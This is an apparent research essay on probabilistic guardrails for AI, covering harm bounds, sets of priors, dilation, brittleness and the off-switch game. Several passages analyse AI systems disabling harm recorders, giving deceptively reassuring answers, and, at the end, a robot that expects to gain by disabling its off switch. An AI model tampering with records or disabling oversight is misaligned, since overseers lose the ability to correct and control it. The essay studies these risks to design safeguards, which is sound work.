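The general result allows each observation to depend on earlier ones in any way, and allows hypotheses to make identical predictions. The posterior of the true hypothesis may then never approach 1, but it is unlikely to become very small. The explanation uses the inverse of that posterior (1 divided by it).

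Let w be the current posterior of the true hypothesis. The next observation z has probability p(z) under the true hypothesis and m(z) under the posterior-weighted average of all the hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, the new posterior is w p(z) ÷ m(z), so the new inverse is m(z) ÷ (w p(z)). Since z really does occur with probability p(z), the expected value of the new inverse is

Σ p(z) × m(z) ÷ (w p(z)) = Σ m(z) ÷ w ≤ 1/w

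The p(z) cancels, and the m(z) add up to at most 1. The inverse posterior therefore does not rise in expectation.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how high such a quantity can ever climb, and *SCARCE* (2026) proves it in a few lines. Suppose we stop watching when the quantity first reaches 20 times its starting value. Its expected value when we stop is at most the starting value. If it had more than a 1 in 20 chance of getting that high, those cases alone would push the expected value above the start. For any δ between 0 and 1, the same argument gives the central result:

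With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior.

If the prior is 0.01, the inverse of the posterior starts at 100. With δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that it ever reaches 2,000, however long the run lasts. So with at least 95% probability, the posterior never falls below 0.0005.

No general argument could give a much better bound. Bengio and colleagues construct a case where a rival hypothesis is certain that the first observation will be a 1, the true hypothesis gives this probability δ, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, there is a 5% chance that its posterior drops to about 0.000505 after the first observation and stays there forever.

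### From the posterior to a bound on harm

The guardrail can now discard every hypothesis whose posterior is below a cut-off, as long as the cut-off is less than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis. In the example, the cut-off must be below 0.0005. With at least 95% probability, the guardrail never discards the true hypothesis, and the true probability of harm is then at most the highest probability given by any remaining hypothesis.

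This holds at every step and for every possible action at once, so an agent can search for an action with a low bound without weakening the guarantee. Such a search could weaken it if each action had its own separate prediction set.

Bengio and colleagues use a slightly more inclusive test, which compares a hypothesis's posterior with the combined posterior of that hypothesis and every more probable one. Their proof also works for the simple cut-off, which never gives a higher bound.

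They also derive a weaker bound that needs no cut-off:

true probability of harm ≤ largest value of (posterior × probability of harm) ÷ (δ × prior of the true hypothesis)

With the same numbers, this multiplies the largest product by 2,000. Suppose that the list has three hypotheses, none with a prior below 0.01, and that the data have led to these posteriors:

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
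|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.1% | 0.00095 |
| B | 0.049 | 2% | 0.00098 |
| C | 0.001 | 60% | 0.0006 |

The methods give very different answers about the same action:

| Method | Reported probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 0.25% |
| Rule for independent data | 2% |
| Highest above the cut-off | 60% |
| Weaker bound | 196% |

The weaker bound is useless here because no probability exceeds 100%. It could show that the risk was below 1% only if every product were below 0.000005. The cut-off gives a meaningful answer, but one that comes entirely from a hypothesis that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true.

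In an earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter propose an agent that keeps just enough of the most probable hypotheses to cover a chosen share of the posterior, such as 95%, and maximises reward in the worst case among them. Even with a 99% share, the agent would drop hypothesis C. The share would have to exceed 99.95% to guarantee that the agent keeps every hypothesis with a posterior of at least 0.0005.

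The cut-off is also stricter than the expected-utility test in the overseer's example. Suppose that a mismatched system always causes harm if it acts. With a prior of 0.1 on H2 and δ = 0.05, the cut-off is just under 0.005. The reassuring statement has a likelihood ratio of 10, which lowers the posterior of H2 only to 0.011, so the guardrail still blocks the system. The statement would need a likelihood ratio above 22 to pass the guardrail, but only 1.11 to pass the expected-utility test with the base prior. The guardrail does not account for the benefits of acting or, once a hypothesis is above the cut-off, for how probable that hypothesis is.

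### Why the prior still matters

For this guarantee to hold, the overseer only needs to know a lower bound on the weight that the prior gives to the true hypothesis, and nobody has to believe that the prior is correct. That bound is hard to know without knowing which hypothesis is true.

The bound is still sensitive to the prior through a single number, the overseer's lower limit on the weight. If the overseer can say only that the weight is at least 0.001, rather than 0.01, the cut-off falls tenfold to 0.00005 and the weaker bound's multiplier rises to 20,000. This may bring back hypotheses that the guardrail had discarded. If one of them had a posterior of 0.0001 and gave a 95% chance of harm, the bound in the example would rise from 60% to 95%.

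If N hypotheses have equal weight, the true one has a prior of 1/N. On an infinite list, the priors have no positive minimum, because they must add up to 1. One common choice halves the prior for every extra bit in a hypothesis's description. A true hypothesis that takes 100 bits to describe then has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and the cut-off has to be lower still. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio says that the results assume a "sufficiently broad prior". But spreading the prior over more hypotheses leaves less weight for the true one, so a list more likely to contain the truth also makes the guardrail more cautious.

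Informative data can shorten the list of plausible hypotheses. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) uses Ville's inequality in the same way for a controller that must keep the true location on its list of possible locations. It also proves a lower bound on the information needed to shorten such a list. Reducing 1,024 equally likely possibilities to two, with at most a 5% chance of dropping the true one, takes at least 8.3 bits.

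### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit problem with 10 arms. Each arm has a known list of 10 features, each 0 or 1, and a hidden list of the same form determines which features earn reward. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both lists have a 1, and each pull adds random noise. The agent starts by giving all 1,024 possible hidden lists equal probability, and it tends to choose arms with higher expected rewards.

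If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The most rewarding arms are therefore the most dangerous, much as pursuing profit can conflict with safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every arm. The team ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, at several limits on the probability of an explosion.

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
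| True probability of harm, which a real guardrail could not know | Almost no deaths at low limits, many at a limit of 10% |
| Average over the posterior | No deaths at low limits; frequent deaths at higher ones, usually with less reward than the guardrail that knows the truth |
| Most cautious hypothesis above a cut-off | With a low cut-off, few deaths and little reward; with a high one, frequent deaths |
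| Rule for independent data | About as cautious as a low cut-off |

Even with perfect knowledge of the risks, deaths still occurred at the 10% limit because the risk accumulates over steps. An agent that took a 10% risk at each of 25 steps would have a 93% chance of dying. The limit on each action therefore has to be much lower than the risk an overseer would accept for a whole task.

With intermediate cut-offs, the cautious guardrail performed about as well as the simple average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. Its advantage is its guarantee, which requires a very low cut-off. Each of the 1,024 hypotheses has a prior of about 0.001, so 95% assurance needs a cut-off below 0.00005. Lowering the cut-off can only make the guardrail more cautious, and with a cut-off near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action.

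The team also checked how often the bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm. At high cut-offs, this happened much more often overall than the theorem guarantees, but the bound was usually too low for actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion. The good overall rate came from safer actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less. An overseer who tests a guardrail should therefore measure its accuracy separately on dangerous actions.

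I think the experiment is a fair illustration of the theory but weak evidence that the method would be useful in practice. The team could calculate every posterior exactly, and the true hypothesis was always among those considered, with the same prior as the others.

### Harm that the records miss

A guardrail learns about harm from records that can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues compare a hypothesis that predicts when harm has occurred with one that predicts when the system will record harm. As long as harm is recorded correctly, both make the same predictions, so no amount of data moves their relative odds from the prior odds.

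The "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" hypotheses make different predictions about an action such as disabling the recorder. Suppose they are the only two hypotheses, with prior odds of 10 to 1 in favour of "harm was recorded". Under "harm occurred", disabling the recorder has a 99% chance of causing harm. Under "harm was recorded", it has no chance, because nothing would be recorded. The average over the posterior is 9%, so a guardrail that limits the average to 10% allows the action, while one that uses the most cautious hypothesis above a cut-off of 0.0005 blocks it.

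This protection also depends on the prior. If the prior odds against "harm occurred" were 10,000 to 1, its posterior would be about 0.0001, and the guardrail would exclude it. More data from a working recorder could not change that.

Once the recorder fails, harm can occur without being recorded. The data then favour the hypothesis "harm was recorded" over "harm occurred", the one the overseer cares about, because only the first predicted the record correctly. The guardrail therefore has to block the first attempt to tamper with the recorder. Bengio and colleagues show that the probability that both hypotheses remain plausible until the first failure approaches 1 as the plausibility cut-off approaches zero. The "harm occurred" hypothesis must also count tampering as harmful, or the guardrail has no basis for blocking it.

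### Open problems

The guarantee assumes exact posteriors, which nobody can calculate for a realistic system. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate them. Bengio points out that these estimates can approach the exact posterior with more computation, even with finite data, so this kind of safety could improve as computing power grows.

The guardrail also has to search for the most cautious plausible hypothesis each time the system proposes an action. If it misses that hypothesis, the risk it reports will be too low, as with an incomplete search over priors. A complete explanation of all the data would probably be too large to search over, so Bengio and colleagues want bounds that work with partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong.

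Estimation errors are especially dangerous when an agent can look for them. The guarantee covers every action at once only if the probabilities are exact. If a neural network underestimates the risk of a few unusual actions, an agent may learn to choose them because its other actions keep getting blocked.

The guardrail could instead block harmless actions, because a simple hypothesis could fit any amount of data and still predict that those actions cause harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest learning from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour, but they don't bound how much useful activity the guardrail would prevent. They also leave open how to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into an event with a probability. One proposal is to keep several interpretations of the description and give each a probability.

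### Guaranteed safe AI

The harm bound is part of a larger research programme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems with three components: a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a safety specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm, so Bengio and colleagues' guardrail would be a verifier.

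The world model can include both ordinary probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing possible human behaviours and requiring the verifier to check the specification against each one. This is a worst-case check over a set, and it would depend on the list being complete.

They give two replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that any safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. The second is that an AI system could carry out complicated dangerous plans only if sufficiently accurate models were possible. The second reply seems weaker to me, because the dangerous system might have such a model when its overseers do not. Small errors also add up. If a world model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering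 1,000 steps supports only about 37% confidence that the system will meet its specification.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million, but its plans have changed. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine learning team because it expected general AI models to gain the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) reports that £18 million had moved to mathematical tools. Ammann also thought countries had become less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity.

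The updated plan still uses an upper bound on the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing, as an example of a specification. It also aims to extend formal verification to models with imprecise probabilities. These tools could eventually help check certificates over sets of priors, but the plan describes applications to software and physical systems, not to the objectives of AI models.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

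Bengio's own work has moved towards a different kind of guardrail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals and blocks another system's action if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. It would also reject questions whose premise has a probability near zero, because dividing by that probability makes the answer unreliable.

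*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit LawZero, develops this design. The predictor is trained to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and is never rewarded for the consequences of its answers. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail compares the log-odds of harm with and without it, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. The guardrail uses the average over the posterior with a conservative threshold, not the most cautious plausible hypothesis. Under this average, hypothesis C in the earlier example would add only 0.06 percentage points to the predicted risk.

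Their new theorem concerns whether training would produce a predictor that causes harm despite the guardrail:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group with similar training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that R should be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. If harm required 10,000 errors, each with an independent probability of 1%, the chance of all of them occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

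Nobody can calculate C or R directly for a real system. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that R is small, but failing to find them would not prove it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also excludes deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and larger agentic systems built on the predictor.

The theorem measures danger using the honest posterior, but Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say it does not show whether that posterior reflects the relevant hazards. A perfectly honest predictor could still give the hypothesis "harm occurred" a posterior of 0.0001 because the hypothesis had a low prior and the records could not distinguish it from "harm was recorded". A guardrail that averaged over that posterior would assign almost no risk to disabling the recorder.

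## Why broad sets of priors can give empty bounds

An overseer who worries that a single prior gives too little weight to a real danger will want to widen the set of priors until it includes every opinion someone could reasonably hold. But if the set is wide enough, the lower posterior is 0 and the upper posterior is 1 whatever the evidence. This can happen even with sets that look reasonable.

### Near-ignorance

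Suppose the overseer assumes only that the prior on H1 lies strictly between 0 and 1. The reassuring statement multiplies the odds on H1 by 10, so a prior of 1/11 gives a posterior of 0.5, and a prior of 1/1000 gives a posterior of about 1%. For any posterior between 0 and 1, dividing its odds by 10 gives a prior in the set that leads to it. Updating therefore changes every prior in the set, but the posteriors still cover the whole range between 0 and 1. The same would be true if the statement multiplied the odds by 10 million, because the overseer could divide by 10 million instead.

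A serious argument for starting with the full range of probabilities, from 0 to 1, is that equal weights depend on how someone lists the possibilities. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* gives the example of an urn of marbles of unknown colours. With equal weights, the probability of drawing a black marble is 1/2 if the list is "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if the list is the eleven basic colour terms of English. Similarly, the hypothesis that the objective matches the stated values gets 1/2 if it is listed with a single hypothesis of mismatch, but 1/11 if it is listed with ten kinds of mismatch. The statistician Peter Walley proved that only the full range avoids this dependence while also favouring no possibility over another.

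Walley's solution was near-ignorance, which means using a set of priors that constrains how cases relate to each other but not the probability of any outcome in the next case. In the best-known version, the imprecise Dirichlet model, the analyst reasons as if they had already seen a small number s of imaginary cases, without specifying how those turned out. If 99 of 100 real systems then turn out to have matching objectives, the probability that the next one matches lies between 99/(100 + s) and (99 + s)/(100 + s). For s = 2, the data narrow the range from between 0 and 1 to between 0.971 and 0.990.

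It learns only because someone saw each outcome directly. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) proves that learning stops if the analyst sees the outcomes only through a test that can err in both directions, however small the error rates. Suppose an audit passes all 100 systems, and it wrongly passes a mismatched system one time in a thousand. If all 100 were mismatched, the chance of this result would be 10⁻³⁰⁰. Because that chance is above zero, some priors in the set favor mismatch strongly enough to outweigh the audit results. The lower probability that the next system matches therefore stays at 0. With a single prior, an analyst could safely ignore this error rate. Piatti and colleagues conclude that whether an error rate is small enough to ignore depends on how weak the prior beliefs are. Nobody observes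 an AI system's objective directly, so near-ignorance about objectives would block learning in the same way.

### Removing the extreme priors

Philosophers call this failure to learn belief inertia. In Vallinder's main example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and gets 500 heads, but their probability for heads on the next flip still ranges from 0 to 1. James Joyce, a philosopher who defends sets of priors, accepts this result. He thinks that learning requires some prior opinion about what the data would show, and that a truly ignorant person has none.

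Joyce also describes a possible repair, without endorsing it. It removes any prior that starts out nearly certain of heads or tails, or that excludes a whole range of biases. Removing extreme priors works in the overseer's problem, which has two hypotheses and known likelihoods. If every prior in the set gives H1 a probability of at least 0.1, a likelihood ratio of 90 is enough to certify acting.

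Requiring every prior to start with a probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9 does not fix the problem for the coin. One permitted prior is equivalent to having already seen 3,100 heads and 400 tails. Its probability of heads starts at 0.886 and falls only to 0.8 after 500 heads in 1,000 real flips. Other permitted priors change even less, so the range after the flips still includes everything between 0.1 and 0.9. Vallinder proves that this happens for any such limits and any sequence of flips.

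Learning becomes possible if the total number of imaginary flips in each prior is limited. With a limit of 10, the range after the 1,000 real flips is 0.495 to 0.505. Vallinder suggests keeping the ratio of imaginary heads to imaginary tails within fixed limits, but this can't be enough, because it restricts only the starting probability. A ratio limit of 9 would still permit the prior with 3,100 heads and 400 tails.

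A limit of 10 is a strong claim about how quickly opinions should give way to data, and someone who knows nothing about the coin has no grounds for it. Vallinder presents this as a dilemma for anyone who adopted a set of priors to avoid going beyond the evidence, since every constraint that restores learning also goes beyond it. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, counts the failure to learn as a reason to reject the full range from 0 to 1. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of imprecise beliefs avoids inertia. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, points out another problem, that a person's beliefs could depend on whether they first thought of a possibility before or after seeing the evidence.

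### A statement of unknown reliability

Bounds can also become empty when the prior on the hypothesis is perfectly precise. Suppose the prior on H1 is exactly 0.5. The system reports either that its objective matches its stated values or that it does not, and the report is accurate with probability q under either hypothesis. Nobody knows q. If the system reports a match,

posterior of H1 = 0.5q ÷ (0.5q + 0.5(1 − q)) = q

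If the system reports a mismatch, the posterior is 1 − q. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, either report widens the overseer's probability from exactly 0.5 to the whole interval [0, 1].

This is an extreme case of dilation, which Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman first studied systematically in 1993. They showed that dilation requires doubt about whether the evidence supports the hypothesis or counts against it, and *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) reviews and extends their results. If the overseer knows that q is between 0.4 and 0.9, a report of a match gives a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, and a report of a mismatch gives one between 0.1 and 0.6. Either report replaces the original probability of 0.5 with a range that includes it. If the overseer knows that q is at least 0.6, the ranges are 0.6 to 1 and 0 to 0.4. These ranges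 are also wide, but a match now raises the probability and a mismatch lowers it.

Dilation doesn't always prevent a decision. With a prior of exactly 0.95, acting is still certified after a report of a match if q is at least 10/29 (about 0.345). Because this lower limit is weak, an experiment on models with known objectives might establish it without measuring q accurately.

### Is dilation a defect?

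I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone with a single prior never expects to lose by looking at free information before deciding. Dilation seems to contradict this. In the earlier example with a prior of 0.95, an overseer who applies maximin can know in advance that they will abandon a good plan whatever the system outputs. Wasserman and Seidenfeld disagree about how much this matters, and Wasserman finds such reversals unacceptable.

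The objection seems stronger when the evidence looks irrelevant. Gong and Meng, in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, discuss a puzzle by Andrew Gelman in which the greatest boxer fights the greatest wrestler and someone tosses a fair coin. A witness to both says the coin landed heads if the boxer won and tails if the wrestler won. By the same arithmetic as before, the probability of heads now equals the boxer's chance of winning, about which nobody knows anything.

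Constantinos Goutis, in a published comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, argued that conditioning reveals uncertainty that was there all along. The overseer knew the probability of H1 but not the probability of H1 together with an accurate report. Wasserman and Seidenfeld agreed, and described dilation as a diagnostic for hidden indeterminacy. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, add that dilation cannot occur if the evidence is known to be independent of the hypothesis, and they accuse critics of equivocating about independence. In the boxing example, the coin is independent of the fight. But it is independent of the witness's statement only if the boxer's chance is exactly one half, and nobody knows that. (Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, have since refuted some of Pedersen and Wheeler's general characterisations,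 but the point about independence follows from the 1993 results.)

The overseer's decision supports Goutis. With a prior of 0.5, acting regardless of the report is worth −45, so before the report arrives, withholding has a certificate against that plan. The overseer could also plan to act only if the system reports a match. That plan is worth 55q − 50, which ranges from −50 to +5, so withholding has no certificate against it. After either report, acting is worth anything from −100 to +10, and withholding no longer has a certificate against acting. The uncertainty affected the decision from the start, but the overseer missed it by listing too few alternatives.

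Another response is to change how people update. Under Henry Kyburg's theory, people always use the most precise estimate available, so they would keep the 0.5 and ignore the report. Gong and Meng compare the usual method, which applies Bayes' rule to every prior, with two older rules. The usual method is the most prone to dilation, but it is the only one of the three that never leads to a sure loss. Switching to either older rule would not help with the report of unknown reliability, because the three rules disagree only when the probability of the evidence is imprecise, and here the system reports a match with probability 0.5 whatever q is.

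Dempster's rule, one of the rivals, gives an informative interval even under complete ignorance about H1. After the original reassuring statement, which has a likelihood ratio of 10, it puts the probability of H1 between 0.9 and 1. But Bayes' rule takes a prior of 0.01 to a posterior of only about 0.09, so 0.9 isn't a lower bound over the set of priors and could not support a certificate.

Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, also consider restricting the permitted sets to those that can't dilate. Whether a set can dilate depends more on its shape than its size. For two independent fair coins and a contamination class with ε = 0.1, the probability of heads on the first coin ranges from 0.45 to 0.55. Seeing the second coin widens the range to between 0.41 and 0.59, whichever way that coin landed. A density ratio class with k = 1.22 gives the same initial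 range, but seeing the second coin doesn't change it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld report that, among a broad family of sets built around a uniform distribution, only density ratio classes are immune to dilation. But if an analyst adds independent random devices with exactly known chances, such as fair coins, to any model with an imprecise probability, even one that uses a density ratio class, some event in the enlarged model will dilate.

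More data may not remove the problem, since *Divisive conditioning* (1997) finds that dilation persists in some robust models as the sample grows. The debate continues, and Fischer (2025), in *Time-slice Bayesianism as a potential solution to the problem of dilation*, defends sets of priors using a version of the view that what is rational at one moment does not depend on what a person believed earlier.

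### Brittleness

Assessors often try to avoid complete ignorance by fixing a few features of the prior, such as its average. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2018), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, show that this may not be enough. In their example, an engineer wants to know the probability that a measurement X, which lies between 0 and 1, reaches a safety limit a. The engineer doesn't know the distribution of X, so the prior is a distribution over possible distributions. The only constraint on the prior is that the means of these distributions average m, which is less than a.

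Before any data are seen, the upper bound on the probability of a value at or beyond a is m/a. Owhadi and colleagues explain it with a child who has a pound of modelling clay and a seesaw that must balance at m. To get as much clay as possible at or beyond a, the child puts some at a and the rest at 0. If a fraction w is at a, balancing at m requires wa = m, so w = m/a. Averaging over many such distributions gives the same limit. For a = 0.75 and m = 0.375, the upper bound is 0.5.

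Now the engineer takes some readings and records them very precisely. The upper bound rises to 1, no matter how many readings there are and even if every one is safely below the limit.

A prior with just two possible distributions comes close to this bound after a single reading of 0.5:

| | Dangerous distribution | Safe distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Where X falls | 99% at 0.8, 1% very close to 0.5 | Almost always near 0.375 |
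| Probability of the recorded reading | 0.01 | 0.000000001 |

A slight adjustment to the safe distribution can make the mean average exactly 0.375. Before the reading, this prior gives X about a 0.1% chance of reaching 0.75. The reading is 10 million times more probable under the dangerous distribution than under the safe one, so the posterior odds favor the dangerous distribution by about 10,000 to 1, and the chance of reaching 0.75 rises to about 99%.

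The worst prior in the table is tailored to the reading of 0.5, which it makes almost impossible under the safe distribution. For a reading of 0.52, the worst prior would be a different one, with its gap at 0.52. The constraint on the mean doesn't rule out such priors, because moving a tiny amount of probability away from one point hardly changes the mean.

Adding more constraints of the same kind doesn't help. Owhadi and colleagues prove that even if an analyst estimating the mean of X specifies a spread-out joint distribution for its first thousand moments (the averages of X, X², X³ and so on), precise enough data will still leave bounds of 0 and 1. Requiring the model to be very close to a trusted one doesn't help either. In another of their examples, cutting a narrow gap around the reading in nearly all of a model's curves moves the posterior estimate of the mean from 0.5 to almost 1,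 although the altered curves are almost indistinguishable from the originals.

### Replies to the brittleness results

Owhadi and colleagues argue that every worst-case prior depends on the data, in reply to the natural objection that nobody would hold a prior with a gap exactly where the reading later fell. The worst-case priors behind the contamination bounds also depend on the data. A rule against priors that depend "too much" on the data would need a definition of "too much" other than "enough to change the answer".

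One way to supply a definition is to exclude distributions that made the data too improbable. Owhadi and colleagues test this by requiring each distribution to give the data a probability within a factor α, up or down, of a reference value. The upper bound then becomes

1 ÷ (1 + (a − m) ÷ (α²m))

With a = 0.75 and m = 0.375, the bound is 0.5 for α = 1, 0.8 for α = 2 and 0.99 for α = 10. Expressed as odds, the bound is the prior odds, m to a − m, multiplied by α², the largest likelihood ratio that the restriction permits. When α = 1, every distribution gives the data the same probability, so the data don't change the bound, but nobody can learn anything from them either. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict.

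The restriction also weakens quickly as readings accumulate if it applies to each reading separately. If every distribution must give each reading a probability within a factor of 1.1 of the reference value, the upper bound is 0.87 after 10 readings and 0.9999 after 50.

Coarser data are a better remedy in this example. Suppose the engineer records only whether each reading was below 0.75.

| Record | Upper bound on the probability that X reaches 0.75 |
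|---|---|
| No readings | 0.5 |
| Any number of readings, each recorded as "below 0.75" | 0.5 |
| The same readings, recorded very precisely | 1 |

A distribution that makes "below 0.75" improbable must put most of its weight at or above 0.75, so it can't be safe. The worst prior therefore cannot make the record improbable under safe distributions alone. The bound still doesn't fall, because the set includes a prior that puts all its weight on a chance of 0.5, and no data can shift that weight. Owhadi and Scovel agree that sufficiently coarse data restore robustness, but they note that the analyst loses some ability to converge on the truth.

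An overseer who uses a system's verbatim answer as evidence is using very fine-grained data. Suppose the overseer knows the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) under each hypothesis to within a factor of 1.1. Over an answer of 100 tokens, the likelihood ratio could still be wrong by a factor of about 190 million. If the overseer instead records only whether the answer was reassuring, there are just two probabilities, one under each hypothesis, and an experiment can estimate both. The overseer should define "reassuring" before reading the answer, because a definition chosen afterwards could be as narrow as the answer itself.

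In a discussion of Owhadi and Scovel's results, the statistician Christian Hennig suggested requiring smooth or single-peaked densities, which would rule out sudden gaps around the data. He also argued that Bayesians can avoid priors that look silly. Owhadi and Scovel answered that if the model leaves out the true distribution, even a smooth and sensible-looking prior can be unstable under small changes. Hennig's advice seems reasonable for physical measurements, because there is no reason to expect a gap at the exact value an engineer happens to read. It is less reassuring for AI systems, because training may have selected a mismatched system for giving the answers that overseers look for. A hypothesis that fits the record suspiciously well is therefore not necessarily silly.

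Density ratio classes prevent the effect because they keep the odds within a factor k of those from the base prior, after the data as well as before. If the base prior gives a 1% posterior probability that X reaches the limit, a class with k = 9 has an upper bound of at most 8.3%, however precise the readings are. But the engineer has to supply a base prior over all the possible distributions and defend its relative weights to within a factor of 9, even for distributions that differ only in a narrow gap, which is much harder than defending an average of 0.375.

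### How wide a set can be and still decide

In the overseer's original choice between acting and withholding, acting has a certificate when the likelihood ratio is at least 10(1 − L)/L, where L is the lowest prior on H1 in the set. Widening the set to include a lower prior on H1 therefore raises the likelihood ratio needed.

| Lowest prior on H1 | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 90 |
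| 0.01 | 990 |
| 0.001 | 9,990 |
| Anything above 0 | No ratio is enough |

An overseer can also work backwards from the evidence. When the hypothetical detector of mismatched systems raises no alarm, its likelihood ratio of 4.75 supports acting if the lowest prior in the set is at least 0.68. The overseer then has to explain why lower priors are unreasonable, perhaps by pointing to the training method or to experience with similar systems. If the only reason to exclude them is that the certificate would otherwise fail, the certificate provides no assurance about the system. Declaring the set before seeing the evidence makes it harder to adjust the set to obtain a certificate.

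Widening the set until nobody could object removes the certificate for withholding as well as the one for acting, so it isn't automatically the cautious choice. But even when the bound on a probability is empty, the possible loss can still be limited. Suppose the set contains every prior on H1, so the overseer knows nothing about its probability, and the overseer can again ask a human to review the task, for +9 under H1 and −2 under H2. Acting could be 100 worse than the best option, and withholding could be 10 worse, but asking is never more than 2 worse.

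## When the set of priors leaves out the true objective

Even a very wide set of priors can miss the truth, because all its members divide their weight among the same list of hypotheses. This leads to the most serious objection to certifying an AI system's decisions:

1. A certificate makes a claim about every prior in the declared set.
2. Each of those priors spreads its weight over objectives that someone thought of.
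3. An objective missing from the list has zero weight under every prior. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by a likelihood, so a weight of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.
4. The certificate would therefore be exactly the same whether or not the missing objective was the true one.

The most debatable step is the claim that the set contains only objectives someone thought of, because an analyst can define a space of objectives by a formula. The space of weighted sums of features, for example, includes infinitely many objectives that nobody has considered individually, although it leaves out others. A space of every objective that a computer program could express would exclude very little, but nobody could calculate the bounds, and they would probably be too wide to support a decision.

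The certificate is still valid for the listed objectives, but the overseer also needs to know how bad the decision could be if the true objective is not on the list.

### A third hypothesis

Suppose a third kind of system, H3, makes the same statements as a matched system (H1) but causes a loss of M if it acts. Its objective might agree with the published values in every training situation but differ from them in the current task.

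Give H3 a prior of 1%, and scale the base prior on the other two hypotheses by 0.99. After the reassuring statement, acting is better than withholding if the following sum is positive:

0.891 × 1 × 10 − 0.099 × 0.1 × 100 − 0.01 × 1 × M = 7.92 − 0.01M

The decision reverses once M exceeds 792, about eight times the loss under H2. If we scale the worst prior in the contamination class with ε = 0.1 in the same way, the threshold is 614. The contamination in that class could be any distribution, but only over H1 and H2.

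Further statements hardly help, because they are equally probable under H1 and H3. Even if they ruled out H2, the limit on M would rise only from 792 to 891.

The 1% is an assumption, and other views of how training works would give a very different figure. In a 2023 analysis that Thorstad discusses in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in training. On that assumption, an objective that goes wrong only in new situations is as probable as the intended one. If H1 and H3 each have a prior of 0.45 and H2 has 0.1, acting is worse than withholding once M exceeds about 7.8.

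Thorstad considers equal weights implausible because current models learn general concepts. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. This is a good reason to give H3 less weight than H1, but it doesn't determine how much less, and the tolerable loss differs about a hundredfold between the two priors.

### The off-switch game

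An AI system that is uncertain about its own objective can also leave the true one off its list. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is meant to benefit a human but is uncertain how much the human would value a certain action. The robot can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

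If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options. Writing U for the action's value to the human, the advantage of waiting is the smaller of these two quantities:

- the probability that U is positive, times its average when positive
- the probability that U is negative, times the average loss when negative

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. The robot believes the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. Asking first raises this to 18, because the human would refuse a booking with negative value.

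Waiting is strictly better than acting only if the robot gives some probability to the action being bad. Suppose it gives a 95% chance that an action is worth +10 and a 5% chance that it is worth −100. Acting at once is worth 4.5, while waiting is worth 9.5 because the human would block the bad action. If the robot's prior omits the bad possibility, acting is worth 10. Waiting is then worth only 9.9 if the human mistakenly stops good actions 1% of the time, so the robot expects to do better by disabling its off switch.

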